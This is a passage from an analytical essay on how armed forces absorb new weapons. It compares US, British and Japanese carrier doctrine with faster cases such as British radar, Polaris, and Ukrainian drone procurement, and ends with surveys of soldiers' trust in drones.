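Lack of money made this worse, because the navy could not afford to replace four early carriers it had acquired before anyone understood what sustained flying required. Their size and layout limited the aircraft they could carry, and therefore the tactics they could use. As a result, officers drew conclusions about carriers in general from poor examples.

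British naval officers valued aircraft, but mainly for finding the enemy fleet, bringing it to battle and helping battleships aim their guns. Wartime experience had made this role seem so clear that few questioned it, and those who did had few ways to test an alternative. Van Tol contrasts Britain's staff colleges, which had low standing, with the American Naval War College, where many future admirals studied or taught.

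### War games and the crowded deck

William Sims, the president of the Naval War College, had campaigned for continuous-aim gunnery as a lieutenant. He wanted the rules of the college's war games to reflect real data, and the faculty wrote regularly to aviators to get it. After 1921 they could also use forecasts of aircraft performance from the navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics.

The players found that a carrier's striking power comes in pulses. A battleship can keep firing, but a carrier launches a group of aircraft and then must wait for them to return, refuel and rearm. The size of the group is therefore very important. Suppose the defenders can stop ten aircraft in one attack. If twelve arrive together, two get through, and if forty arrive, thirty do. The players concluded that a carrier should put as many aircraft as possible in the air, strike first, and make the enemy's carriers its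 main target.

War games at the Naval War College could not show whether a crew could handle many aircraft on a short deck. In 1925 Rear Admiral William Moffett, chief of the Bureau of Aeronautics, sent Captain Joseph Reeves to find out aboard *Langley*, a converted coal ship. Reeves had headed the college's tactics department, and many of the ideas he tested came from the games.

*Innovation in Carrier Aviation* (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, 2011) describes the landing routine that *Langley*'s crew worked out. Each aircraft landed over the stern and caught a wire stretched across the deck. Sailors pushed it forward to a parking area near the bow and raised a wire barrier behind it to protect the parked aircraft if the next pilot missed the wires. When all the aircraft had landed, the sailors moved them back to the stern for the next launch. The crew no longer had to take each aircraft below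 before another could land, and the ship could carry aircraft on deck as well as in the hangar. By 1926 the navy counted *Langley* as an operational unit.

The games had therefore given the navy sound ideas about using a carrier's aircraft before it had an operational carrier, but not a full method for combining several carriers. The doctrinal lag was thus only partly negative.

The Bureau of Aeronautics gave these ideas money and people. It set the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the aviation budget, ran pilot training and had some say in promotions. Control of the budget let it pay steadily for unglamorous equipment such as engine starters and arresting gear. In the mid-1920s Congress also required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, so a young officer who learned to fly could expect senior jobs later, the kind of career path that Rosen's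 theory requires. Moffett ran the bureau from 1921 until his death in 1933, long enough to protect people such as Reeves. He accepted a high rate of peacetime damage to aircraft so that crews could find out what was possible.

### What exercises changed in ships and aircraft

In January 1929 the carrier *Saratoga* made a mock attack on the Panama Canal during Fleet Problem IX, one of the navy's large exercises. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attack took the defenders completely by surprise. A simulated raid on Pearl Harbor succeeded in 1932. The official evaluators treated both results cautiously and focused on operational shortcomings.

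They had some reason to, because, as Van Tol points out, naval aircraft of the 1920s could not carry a bomb capable of sinking a large warship. They could carry torpedoes, but dropping one near a ship with anti-aircraft guns was almost suicidal. An exercise can show that aircraft reach their target, but umpires still have to guess how much damage the aircraft would do.

By 1937 the Naval War College taught a more ambitious view. Its lecture pamphlet *The Employment of Aviation in Naval Warfare* (1937) explains that a fleet could win command of the air around a distant enemy fleet by destroying all its carrier decks. *Need a New Idea?*, an article from the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), identifies the writer as Captain R. K. Turner. But Turner rejected the idea that aircraft alone could defeat a well-trained force. He calculated that it would take 1,200 aircraft to carry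 as many large bombs in one flight as a single battleship carried large shells.

Experience at sea had more immediate effects on design. *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, which were under construction in 1937, had decks planned around *Langley*'s routine. The navy had also learned from its mistake with *Ranger*, the only one it built of five small carriers that a board recommended in 1927. *Ranger* was too small for the torpedo planes that flew from the larger carriers, so in 1934 the bureau asked manufacturers for a new dive-bomber that would give the ship a useful striking force. The winning aircraft reached squadrons in April 1938, and a modified version became the Dauntless, which sank the Japanese carriers at Midway. If the navy had bought all five small carriers before learning that they were too small, it might have been as badly stuck as the British.

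The fleet exercises also revived interest in torpedo planes. The Devastator, designed in 1934, could fly 700 miles with a 1,000-pound torpedo. The Avenger, designed in 1939, could fly 1,200 miles with 1,600 pounds of bombs or a torpedo. The bureau held competitions for dive-bombers about every three years, so several generations of aircraft appeared while the question of how to combine carriers remained unresolved.

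Existing practice could hold design back too. In 1936 Reeves, by then commander of the fleet, demanded fighters that could stop enemy bombers. Some officers in the bureau doubted that such fighters were worth the space, because existing ones were hardly faster than the bombers. When the bureau sought a faster twin-engine fighter in 1937, the fleet's landing rules got in the way. Pilots were supposed to cut their engines just before touching down, at no more than 65 miles an hour. A heavier aircraft would have to land faster and under power, and it might bounce over the barrier into the aircraft parked at the bow. The parking method that had made large air groups possible therefore limited the next generation of aircraft. (The angled flight deck later gave pilots a clear path past the parked aircraft.)

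Although the navy had good methods of testing, it did much less to develop operations with several carriers. It had too few carriers for large trials, but it could have simulated such battles in war games at the Naval War College in Newport. Van Tol found no record that the college did so in the 1930s, and finds this puzzling because Reeves was in a position to ask for it.

### Japan put its carriers together first

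Kowner notes in *Passing the Baton* that Japan was the first country to commission a ship designed and built as a carrier, *Hōshō*. It entered service in December 1922, nine months after *Langley*. From 1937 Japan used carriers to support its army in China. Edwards writes in the *International Journal of Naval History* that this experience taught Japanese officers to concentrate aircraft on one target and keep carriers together for mutual defense.

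In April 1941, a little over 18 years after commissioning its first carrier, *Hōshō*, Japan put its carriers under a single command, the First Air Fleet, which could use them as one force. That December, six of them launched 354 aircraft against Pearl Harbor in two waves.

This gave Japan a lead, but its carriers relied on speed and surprise for protection and had no radar to direct their fighters. When the Americans surprised them at Midway in June 1942, Japan lost all four carriers it had sent. Edwards concludes that American officers who worried about the vulnerability of carriers had been right, although some also wanted to protect the battleship's status.

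Japan also struggled to produce enough aviators and give them influence. Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, finds that the navy created a career path for fliers and a Naval Aviation Department, and that naval aviation developed a culture of hard training and experiment. But the navy paid for new personnel only after parliament had approved the equipment. It was also committed to promoting naval academy graduates as far as captain. These practices limited aviators' representation in the navy, presumably in part because each additional academy graduate would later need a senior post.

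### Aircraft per carrier and pilots per year

According to Edwards, in 1941 the US Navy had 537 tons of carrier for each attack aircraft and the Royal Navy had 1,430. At those ratios, a 20,000-ton American ship would carry about 37 attack aircraft and a British one 14. Edwards attributes the difference to the Bureau of Aeronautics, which insisted on engines and aircraft designed for carriers. The American practice of parking aircraft on the flight deck probably helped as well. But part of the difference was deliberate, because the British accepted the extra weight of armored flight decks on their newest carriers so the ships could survive land-based bombers in the Mediterranean.

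The US Navy and Marine Corps together had 1,402 pilots in 1937, 4,592 in 1941 and 60,095 in 1945, according to annual totals from Hone and colleagues. The average net increase was about 800 a year before the war and almost 14,000 a year during it. The number who completed training was higher, since these totals leave out pilots who died or left. Jones describes Japan's training system as narrow and slow to adapt, but without annual totals for Japan, the effect of policy cannot be separated from that of a smaller economy.

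Britain came to depend on the United States for pilots and aircraft. By November 1944 an American training program was supplying 44 percent of the pilots the Royal Navy required. In a January 1945 attack on oil plants in Sumatra, only 12 of the 124 British carrier aircraft were designed and built in Britain.

### Learning to fight together, 1942 to 1944

After Pearl Harbor the US Navy had to rely on its carriers, but it could not simply substitute them for battleships. In *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, Thomas Hone (2013) calls it a myth that existing doctrine made the change easy.

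American doctrine in 1942 called for each carrier to operate with its own escorts and send its aircraft on a separate strike. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Carrier Versus Carrier (Us Versus Them)*, the main advantage was that the enemy could not find and destroy every carrier at once. However, strikes from different ships often arrived without coordination. The first half of a carrier's strike also had to circle and burn fuel while the crew prepared the second half for launch.

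At Midway, American dive-bombers from different ships attacked separately, and the torpedo squadrons went in without fighter protection and lost nearly all their aircraft. Jones attributes the victory to bold decisions, luck and improvisation. Wildenberg (2005) argues instead in *Midway* that better doctrine decided the battle once the two sides met. Both may be partly right, since American crews were very good at dive-bombing but their commanders had no reliable way to combine the air groups of three ships.

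Even after the victory, Admiral Ernest King, the navy's professional head, ordered the carriers to stay apart until more escorts were available. They therefore fought around Guadalcanal singly or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable fighter direction. By the end of October the Japanese had sunk *Wasp* and *Hornet* and badly damaged *Enterprise*. The captain of *Enterprise*, Osborne Hardison, wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine."

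King's staff issued two bulletins on these battles in March 1943. Frederick Sherman, another carrier commander, wrote a set of principles for grouping ships closely and coordinating their launches and landings. In mid-1943 the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine, PAC-10. According to Thomas Hone, quoted by CIMSEC, it combined scattered tactical publications, bulletins and task force instructions into one publication for the whole fleet. Ships could then move from one group to another without learning a new commander's methods. PAC-10 still let commanders keep their carriers together or separate them, depending on the situation.

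In early 1944 Vice Admiral Marc Mitscher took command of Task Force 58, the main carrier force in the Pacific. Its ships used common radio channels and had radar displays and rooms where specially trained officers tracked every aircraft. At Truk that winter, the force replaced single large attacks with a continuous flow of aircraft. Mitscher's instructions of May 1944 set out the full sequence, from fighter sweeps at dawn to repeated strikes and recoveries.

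| Step | Date | Years after *Langley*'s commissioning in March 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Reeves begins his deck experiments | 1925 | About 3 |
| *Langley* becomes an operational unit | 1926 | About 4 |
| Mock attack on the Panama Canal | January 1929 | About 7 |
| War with Japan begins | December 1941 | Almost 20 |
| King's staff issues bulletins on the 1942 battles | March 1943 | 21 |
| Pacific Fleet issues PAC-10 | Mid-1943 | About 21 |
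| Mitscher issues his task force instructions | May 1944 | About 22 |

The absorption time was therefore about four years for a single carrier and 21 years for several used together. The 21-year count begins with a slow experimental ship. Counting from late 1927, when the large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* entered service, gives 15 to 16 years. Counting from 1938, when the dive-bomber that led to the Dauntless reached squadrons, gives a doctrinal lag of about five years. As with tanks, much of the delay was due to engineering rather than organization.

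The last step, PAC-10, came only about eight months after the losses of October 1942. But the people who produced it had two decades of experience to draw on, and the new *Essex*-class carriers were arriving at the same time, so combat alone does not explain how quickly it appeared. Trent Hone (2009), in *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific*, argues that the navy kept its basic prewar tactical principles and changed only how it applied them.

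Turner had predicted part of this timetable in his 1937 pamphlet. He expected aircraft numbers to stay level in the first year of a war and to rise quickly in the second, when crews would still be inexperienced. He expected large numbers of improved aircraft with skilled crews only in the third. The third year of the Pacific war began in December 1943, just before Task Force 58 started its main campaign. Even with perfect doctrine in 1941, the navy would have had to wait for ships and trained people.

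### Comparing the explanations

Control of aviation separates Britain most clearly from the other two navies. Tsukamoto's paper for the *2014 International Forum on War History* notes that neither Japan nor the United States had an independent air force. American and Japanese fliers stayed in their navies, and both countries developed strong carrier forces. But Britain also had older ships and an aircraft industry that contributed less to naval flying, and it was likely to fight within reach of land-based bombers, so three cases can't show how much of the harm to British carrier aviation came from the Royal Air Force. British carrier aviation still had successes, as in November 1940, when 21 old biplanes from HMS *Illustrious* put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto.

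The threat of a separate air force may have helped the Americans. Army General Billy Mitchell argued publicly that aircraft had made battleships obsolete and that one service should control all aviation. Van Tol thinks Mitchell's campaign pushed the navy to prove what its own fliers could do. This fits the theory that rivalry between services encourages innovation, provided the rival does not win control.

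Career paths explain some of the difference between Britain and the United States, where aviators could expect to command carriers. They explain less about 1942 and 1943. Edwards argues that carriers needed career aviators in command, and counts only two among American admirals before Pearl Harbor. Rosen's theory predicts about that many twenty years after a new career opens. But Admirals Frank Jack Fletcher, who commanded at Midway, and Chester Nimitz were among those who pushed for the new doctrine, and neither was an aviator. Japan was the first to mass its carriers, even though its aviators had limited influence in the navy.

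Treaty limits do not explain the ranking. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States the same total carrier tonnage, 135,000 tons, and Japan only 81,000. It also led the United States to finish *Lexington* and *Saratoga* as carriers instead of battle cruisers. Van Tol first blames the treaties for leaving too few carriers to experiment with, but later finds no strong evidence that Congress would have paid for more carriers without the treaties. His second judgment is more convincing, given how unpopular defense spending was.

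The Pacific gave both American and Japanese officers a reason to take aircraft across an ocean with few airfields. This probably mattered, but Britain, which also planned to send a fleet to Singapore in a war with Japan, didn't develop the same kind of force. Van Tol adds that the early American work owed a lot to technical rivalry with Britain. American officers knew so little about Japanese carrier aircraft that their war games usually gave the enemy the same aircraft as the US Navy.

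Agreement among historians of American carriers is weaker evidence than it seems because their accounts are not independent. Van Tol's article condenses an earlier study by Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, and Jones relies heavily on Thomas and Trent Hone. The contrast between the navies was also less stark than it seems in hindsight. In his chapter in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), Geoffrey Till concludes that the British, American and Japanese navies all underestimated carriers, the British most and the Japanese least, and that they differed only in degree.

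The best-supported explanation is that naval control of aviation and repeated testing allowed the Americans to learn how to use one carrier well, but that they were slow to combine several because they had few carriers, lacked a good defense against bombers until radar arrived, and had senior officers who still planned around battleships. Faster aircraft design would have eased only some of these problems. If the Dauntless had been ready five years earlier, a carrier could have sunk large warships sooner, but the fleet would still have had only a few carriers and no tested plan for using them together.

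### Carriers as a guide to military AI

In *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, Daniels (2023), a researcher at Georgetown University, draws lessons from this history for the Pentagon. He recommends realistic experiments against a specific opponent, which for the United States would now be China. He also stresses the importance of people like Moffett, who could get things done in a bureaucracy and give specialists a route to senior command. He acknowledges that luck played a part, since the attack on Pearl Harbor put the battleships out of action and Japan took risks at Midway.

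The case for realistic experiments is strong, because trials on *Langley* showed whether ideas from the war games would work on a real deck. The advice to focus on one opponent has weaker support, given how little the Americans knew about Japanese carriers. Daniels also makes the change look smoother than it was. He writes that the navy adapted in roughly two decades, but the battles of late 1942, at the end of that period, showed how much it still lacked.

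The comparison between carriers and AI has limits. A carrier was one kind of ship in one service, while AI has uses in every service, from navigation to intelligence analysis. An AI program that works in one setting may fail in another. Private companies, universities and startups lead much of the technical work. The Pentagon's main AI office in 2023 worked at the policy level, while the services would have to build most of the applications and work out how to fight with them.

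The last difference may matter most for adoption. The Bureau of Aeronautics had authority over requirements, money and training for one group of officers, who knew that their careers depended on aircraft. A drone operator, an intelligence analyst and a supply planner may all use AI, but they don't share a career path, and no single bureau could easily promote them all.

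## Cases in which new weapons were absorbed quickly

Historians keep studying tanks and aircraft carriers partly because armed forces struggled to adopt them. Weapons that entered service smoothly gave scholars less to argue about, so the literature probably makes long delays look more normal than they are. Choosing cases because adoption was quick creates the opposite bias, but these cases show how quickly armed forces can adopt a weapon and under what conditions.

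### British radar, 1935 to 1940

On February 26, 1935 (*First field test of radar*, Physics Today), the British scientist Robert Watson-Watt tested whether a receiver could pick up radio waves reflected from an aircraft. A bomber flew near a BBC transmitter at Daventry, and his equipment detected it out to about eight miles (DeGering, *Radar Contact*). Five years later the Royal Air Force used a chain of radar stations to direct its fighters in the Battle of Britain.

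| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1935 | Daventry trial |
| September 1935 | Watson-Watt proposes a coastal chain, and the Air Ministry agrees to pay for five stations |
| August 1936 | Interception trials begin at Biggin Hill |
| September 1936 | First air exercise with radar fails badly |
| March 1937 | RAF takes over the first station |
| August 1937 | Exercise with three stations and an experimental filter room |
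| November 1938 | Filter room at Fighter Command headquarters takes control |
| April 1939 | The chain begins a constant watch |
| July to October 1940 | Battle of Britain |

Absorption therefore took about two years from the first station's handover to the start of the constant watch, and a little over three years to the start of the battle.

The trials at Biggin Hill, a fighter station southeast of London, help explain the speed. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's committee of scientists on air defense, realized that someone on the ground would have to turn radar reports into a course for fighter pilots. He didn't wait for the radar to begin the trials, which started on August 5, 1936. Eight months later they still had no radar station, so the controllers had to get the bombers' positions by other means.

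Tizard's method used equal angles. If the bomber's course makes an angle of 40 degrees with the line between bomber and fighter, the fighter flies at 40 degrees to that line from the other end. The line and the two courses form a triangle with two equal sides, so aircraft flying at the same speed reach the far corner together. If they start 30 miles apart, each flies about 20 miles, which takes roughly six minutes at 200 miles an hour.

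Campbell reports in *Doing ‘All We Can To Help Mr Tizard’* that fighters intercepted the bombers in 26 of 28 runs when the bombers kept to a straight course. Interception was much harder when the bombers could turn, because the controllers had to work out a new course while the old one was already taking the fighters the wrong way. In one trial the station commander saw a mistake and guessed a correction by eye, and the pilot made the interception. Tizard concluded that experienced controllers could do much of the job by judgment. By April 1937, in a set of twenty trials, controllers were bringing fighters to within three miles of the bomber 85 percent of the time, even though the bomber was changing height, speed and course.

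Meanwhile, scientists at Bawdsey, the radar research station on the east coast, worked on how to process the radar reports. Several stations might report the same aircraft in slightly different places, so staff in the filter room compared the reports and passed on a single track. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* says the scientists developed this room in close collaboration with the RAF, and that operators telephoned their results after a more elaborate device proved unreliable. According to a report on the August 1937 exercise, a local control room needed one position a minute for each raid, and a person relaying reports from five stations would have to speak five times as fast as one station's observer. A better radar set would not have solved these problems of staffing and procedure.

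Because the RAF developed the procedures and the equipment side by side, the total time was closer to that of the longer job than to the sum of both. An official RAF history that Campbell quotes also credits the Biggin Hill trials' freedom from "undue guidance from higher authority." Squadron and sector officers solved the problems they would face in war. That freedom caused friction with Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, who complained in December 1937 that he had learned of the next set of trials by chance. Campbell is the daughter of Sholto Douglas, the Air Ministry officer who arranged the trials, and she wants to correct accounts that give Dowding all the credit. Even so, the letters she cites make it hard to credit any one person, or to settle whether Posen's civilians or the officers mattered more.

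Counting from 1935 also makes the RAF look faster than it was. *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (Zimmerman, 2007) traces the system's way of handling information back to the First World War. After German bombers attacked London in 1917, Britain set up a single command for the city's air defense, and in 1925 it founded a corps of ground observers. Radar gave this organization much earlier warning of raids, but the RAF already had the job of directing fighters against bombers.

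The system still had gaps in 1940. On August 15, inexperienced operators in the north estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft when more than 100 were coming. The RAF Museum's *RADAR* describes how Fighter Command struggled after the Germans turned to bombing at night, because a pilot three miles from a bomber could not see it in the dark. Watson-Watt had predicted this switch in early 1936, but radar sets that worked well inside a fighter arrived only in 1941. Night defense took longer than day defense mainly because the engineering was harder, since the same people faced the same enemy in both.

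### The angled flight deck

Jets increased the danger of overshooting into aircraft parked at the bow, because they landed faster than propeller aircraft and with their engines running. An angled deck points the landing path to the left of the bow, so a pilot who misses the arresting wires can accelerate, take off and try again.

Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011), in *The Development of the Angled-Deck Aircraft Carrier*, date the idea of an angled flight deck to a British meeting on August 7, 1951, where Captain Dennis Cambell of the Royal Navy presented it. He mentioned it to visiting American officers in September. In spring 1952 the US Navy tested the idea by painting an angled landing area on the deck of the carrier *Midway*. It began rebuilding *Antietam* with an angled deck late that summer and tested the ship at sea in January 1953. An air group then spent just over two months learning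 to use the new deck. One squadron commander called landing a jet on it "sheer bliss." In October 1955 the US Navy commissioned *Forrestal*, which it had redesigned during construction to include an angled deck.

The new deck made an existing job safer, and no group of officers lost a mission or a career because of it. Personal contact between the two navies also helped. Hone and colleagues note in their longer study that the navies had hidden their advances from each other between the wars but cooperated closely after 1945 and exchanged test pilots.

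The four years from idea to new carrier do not include the long search for the right design that came before. In the winter of 1944–45, a Royal Navy committee identified the problem of landing jets on carriers. British engineers then spent about six years on a flexible rubber deck on which jets without wheels would land on their bellies. Eric Brown, the first pilot to try it, nearly died, but he later made dozens of successful landings and recommended it. The rubber deck worked but left too little room to line up aircraft for the next launch, so the engineers dropped it in favor of Cambell's idea. Ten years passed between the identification of the problem and *Forrestal*, and crews needed only a few months of that time to learn the new method. Faster design and testing would have saved far more time here than in the US Navy's effort to learn to combine its carriers.

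The US Navy was slower to accept another British invention, the steam catapult, which was powerful enough to launch heavy jets. Its engineers knew about the British work but ranked it behind two designs of their own. They also feared that the catapult, which ran on steam at 350 pounds per square inch, would fail at the 600 pounds that American ships produced. The British sent a ship to Philadelphia in January 1952 to demonstrate it. The trials went well, and the head of the US Navy made the engineers adopt it. Hone and colleagues see more than stubbornness in the engineers' resistance, since their worry about the pressure was reasonable until someone tested it.

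### Polaris

In five years, the US Navy built its first submarine-launched ballistic missile force, although the mission was new to it. In November 1955 it created the Special Projects Office under Rear Admiral William Raborn, outside the bureaus that normally bought ships, aircraft and guns. Raborn had his own budget and the backing of the navy's top officer. His office first worked on a seagoing version of an Army missile and switched in late 1956 to Polaris, which used safer solid fuel. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the government brought the deadline forward.

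To meet the accelerated schedule for Polaris, the US Navy accepted a shorter range for the first missiles and cut apart a submarine already under construction to insert a section for sixteen of them. The *George Washington* entered service in December 1959, fired its first missiles from underwater in July 1960 and left on its first patrol in November. The navy gave each missile submarine two crews, who took turns at sea so that the ship could spend more time on patrol.

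The Polaris program office was famous for PERT, a method of charting how each task depended on others, and many people credited PERT for the program's success. In his history of the program, Sapolsky argues that PERT did little to speed up the work but impressed outsiders, who then interfered less. If he is right, freedom from interference mattered more than the management technique. The mission also made adoption simpler, because a missile submarine had to stay hidden and be ready to fire but did not need to coordinate its movements with a fleet as a carrier did. Few other programs have had so much money and political support, so Polaris is a poor guide to how quickly an ordinary program can adopt a new weapon.

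### German assault tactics in the First World War

The German army changed its infantry tactics while fighting on several fronts. In 1915 it set up an experimental assault unit, and Captain Willy Rohr took command late that summer. His men practiced attacking in small teams on copies of enemy trenches, using grenades, flamethrowers, light mortars and machine guns. The unit fought at Verdun in February 1916, and that May the high command told its armies in the west to send officers and sergeants to learn from Rohr. By the end of the year most of those armies had assault battalions. The army issued a manual on the attack in January 1918, and selected divisions then trained for several weeks. The spring offensive began on March 21, about two and a half years after Rohr took over.

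Rohr's unit tested methods, used them in battle and taught them to others. This helped close the kind of gap that Catignani found in Afghanistan between what soldiers learn and what their army learns. Historians disagree about who deserves the credit. Timothy Lupfer's *The Dynamics of Doctrine* (1981) emphasizes the high command's system for collecting ideas from the front and turning them into doctrine, while Bruce Gudmundsson's *Stormtroop Tactics* (1989) gives more weight to front-line units. Both were probably necessary, since most of the methods came from the front but only the high command could withdraw whole divisions for retraining.

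The army learned the new tactics quickly, but they did not win the war or make up for its shortages of men, transport and supplies. It had put many of its fittest men into the attacking divisions and could not replace the ones it lost.

### How Ukraine cut its approval times

Ukraine provides the best recent figures on how far a government can shorten its own procedures. *How Ukraine Rebuilt Its Military Acquisition System Around Commercial Technology*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates how long each stage of acquisition took before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.

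| Stage | Before the invasion | After the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what is needed | 3 to 6 months | Weeks to a few months |
| Concept and prototype | 3 to 20 years | A few weeks to 6 months |
| Testing and approval | 1 to 2 years | Up to 3 months, often 2 weeks for uncrewed systems |
| Contracting | 6 months to 1 year | 1 to 6 months |
| Production and delivery | 2 to 5 years | 3 months to 1 year |

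The government shortened approval mainly by dropping steps. New weapons used to go through factory tests, state trials and a cataloging process before the armed forces could add them to their inventory. Now a new system needs only permission for limited use in wartime. The manufacturer submits five documents, and for drones and electronic jammers, a directorate of the General Staff runs the tests and issues the approval. Officials expect every system to go through the full process after the war.

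The times come largely from interviews, and the two columns cover different kinds of product. The earlier column includes state projects that had dragged on for decades, some of them used for corruption, while many of the later products are cheap drones based on commercial parts. Sources also differ on how long approval used to take. In October 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, who later became defense minister, said that approval time had fallen from up to several months to a few days, as Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported. Approval became much faster in all the accounts, but the size of the reduction depends on which steps each one includes.

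Even after a two-week approval, contracting and delivery take another four to eighteen months by these estimates. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The Ministry of Defence expedites the procurement process* that 41 percent of the drone types approved in 2024 got a first ministry contract within three months, as did nearly 82 percent of electronic warfare systems. The other drone types waited longer or never got a ministry contract, although military units can also buy equipment directly.

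Ukraine's government has kept removing steps from the approval process. Until March 2, 2026, a product could not get technical approval unless a state buyer had confirmed a need for it, according to a law firm's summary, Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*. For drones and tactical jammers, the manufacturer's own quality certificate is now enough for a purchase, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*.

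After a weapon is approved, units still have to learn to use it. Steckler reports that, according to Ukrainian soldiers, pilots of small attack drones need about three months to become minimally effective. If a drone is approved and contracted quickly, training may therefore take longer than the paperwork, unless the pilots already know a similar model.

Ukraine can take these risks mainly because it loses little when equipment fails. When Steckler asked about equipment that fails at the front, a soldier answered, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works if the drone costs a few hundred dollars, other models are available and the pilot is some distance away.

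### LUCAS and the F-16

The United States also delivered a cheap drone quickly. The Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System, or LUCAS, is a one-way attack drone made by SpektreWorks, a small company that may have had as few as fifteen employees. Steckler writes that the company won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat in the war with Iran less than a year later. The money came through a Pentagon program set up in 2022 to get promising technology into service quickly.

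LUCAS had a head start because its designers copied the Iranian Shahed drone. Russia had already used Shaheds in large numbers against Ukraine, so American planners could see that the design worked and how to use it. A new design would have needed more engineering and tactical experimentation. LUCAS was in combat within a year, but that doesn't show that units used it well.

Ukraine took longer to absorb the F-16, although the aircraft had been in service since the 1970s and Ukraine urgently needed it. The United States agreed to the transfer in May 2023, and experienced Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterward. The first jets arrived in August 2024, fifteen months after the decision. Ukraine then needed several more months before it could fly them consistently and with noticeable effect, and it lost aircraft during that time in crashes linked to pilot error.

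Ukraine absorbed the jets within months of delivery, because much of the training came first. If it had received them in May 2023, it would have had almost nobody to fly or maintain them. Pilots used to Soviet-designed aircraft had to learn different controls, weapons and procedures, and mechanics had to learn the new aircraft too. Some of the delay was political, because the allies took time to decide how many jets to give and when, but training and support would still have taken a long time. Faster design could not have helped, because the design was already finished.

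### The price of haste

The US Army issued the M-16 rifle in large numbers before it had worked out the ammunition, training and maintenance. It bought its first large batch in 1963 and many more after it sent combat units to Vietnam in 1965. Soldiers and marines soon reported that the rifle jammed in firefights. A congressional subcommittee investigated in 1967 and put much of the blame on the Army's switch to a gunpowder that left more residue and made the rifle fire faster than its designers had intended. Many men also had no cleaning kits and little instruction in caring for the rifle. The Army later chrome-plated the chamber to resist corrosion, changed other parts, and improved training and cleaning supplies.

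The rifle's original design was basically sound, and later versions served for decades. The Army had changed the ammunition without testing it enough with the rifle, and had neglected maintenance and training. A soldier whose rifle jams in a firefight can't switch to another model the way a Ukrainian drone unit can.

Rushing development can also delay a weapon. The United States contracted for THAAD, a system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in 1992 and began tests in 1995. Lockheed, the manufacturer, blamed the years of failures that followed on rushed development and poor quality control, and the Army did not receive its first system until 2008. In the early 2000s, the Army issued body armor that it had not tested. Steckler uses such cases to argue that governments should modernize testing rather than abolish it.

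### Which conditions recur

The table compares the cases by five conditions that might explain why forces absorbed the weapons quickly. The entries are judgments, and some could reasonably be different. "Existing role" means the force already did the job the weapon was for.

| Case | Time | Acute threat | Existing role | Early users | Protected authority | Cheap failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
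| British radar | 4 years, first trial to constant watch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | In trials |
| Angled deck | 4 years, idea to new carrier | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | In trials |
| Polaris | 5 years, new office to first patrol | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| German assault tactics | 2.5 years, Rohr's command to general offensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In trials |
| Ukrainian drones | 4 to 18 months, approval to delivery | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
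| LUCAS | Under 1 year, contract to combat | Partly | Partly | Unclear | Partly | Yes |
| F-16 in Ukraine | Over 15 months, decision to effective use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

An acute threat helps a government drop procedures and spend money, but pilots still need training. Ukraine faced the same enemy when it adopted cheap drones and F-16s, and the jets took much longer. The angled carrier deck spread quickly without an urgent threat. Posen is probably right that danger draws attention to a change, but how long the change takes also depends on what people have to learn.

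In most of these cases, the weapon improved a job that the force already did, and its future users helped work out how to use it. Mistakes usually wasted little time or money, at least at first. Controllers at Biggin Hill who failed to direct fighters to a friendly bomber could try again the same day, and the US Navy tested the angled deck by painting its outline on an existing flight deck. Polaris is the exception, because its mission was new and its mistakes were expensive. Its special office and huge budget may have made up for this, but a single program is weak evidence that they did.

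These conditions don't guarantee quick adoption. The US Navy met most of them between the wars but was still slow to operate its carriers together, partly because it had too few to practice with. By contrast, the RAF could practice interceptions repeatedly with ordinary aircraft before the radar stations were ready, and Ukrainian units constantly get new drones. A force that has only a few examples of a weapon may learn slowly even if its people are willing.

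## Surveys and experiments on whether soldiers accept AI and uncrewed weapons

A weapon may also go unused because its intended users don't trust it. Researchers have studied this by asking soldiers which weapons they would be willing to use, and by counting how often people take a machine's advice during a task. These studies measure attitudes and choices at one moment and don't follow a unit from delivery to effective use, so they can suggest causes of doctrinal lag but can't measure its length.

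### Ground controllers and armed drones

*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider 2018) reports a survey of about 450 American service members who help direct air strikes from the ground. They were joint terminal attack controllers, who can clear an aircraft to release its weapons, and joint fires observers, who supply information about targets. In 2014 and early 2015, they said whether they would prefer a crewed aircraft or an armed drone in various hypothetical situations. The drones were remotely piloted, so the survey was about uncrewed aircraft, not AI.

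Almost 90 percent of respondents preferred crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of hitting friendly troops was high. When the situation was dangerous for both the troops and the aircrew, 63 percent preferred them. A reply in War on the Rocks argues that the respondents had almost certainly never been in a situation that was dangerous for both.

Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Respondents had two main objections to drones. The first was that the camera's narrow "soda straw" view makes it hard for the pilot to follow a confused battle. A reply from the think tank CNAS (2018) argues that better drones could solve this. The second objection was that a remote pilot doesn't share the danger, which no improvement to the drone would change.

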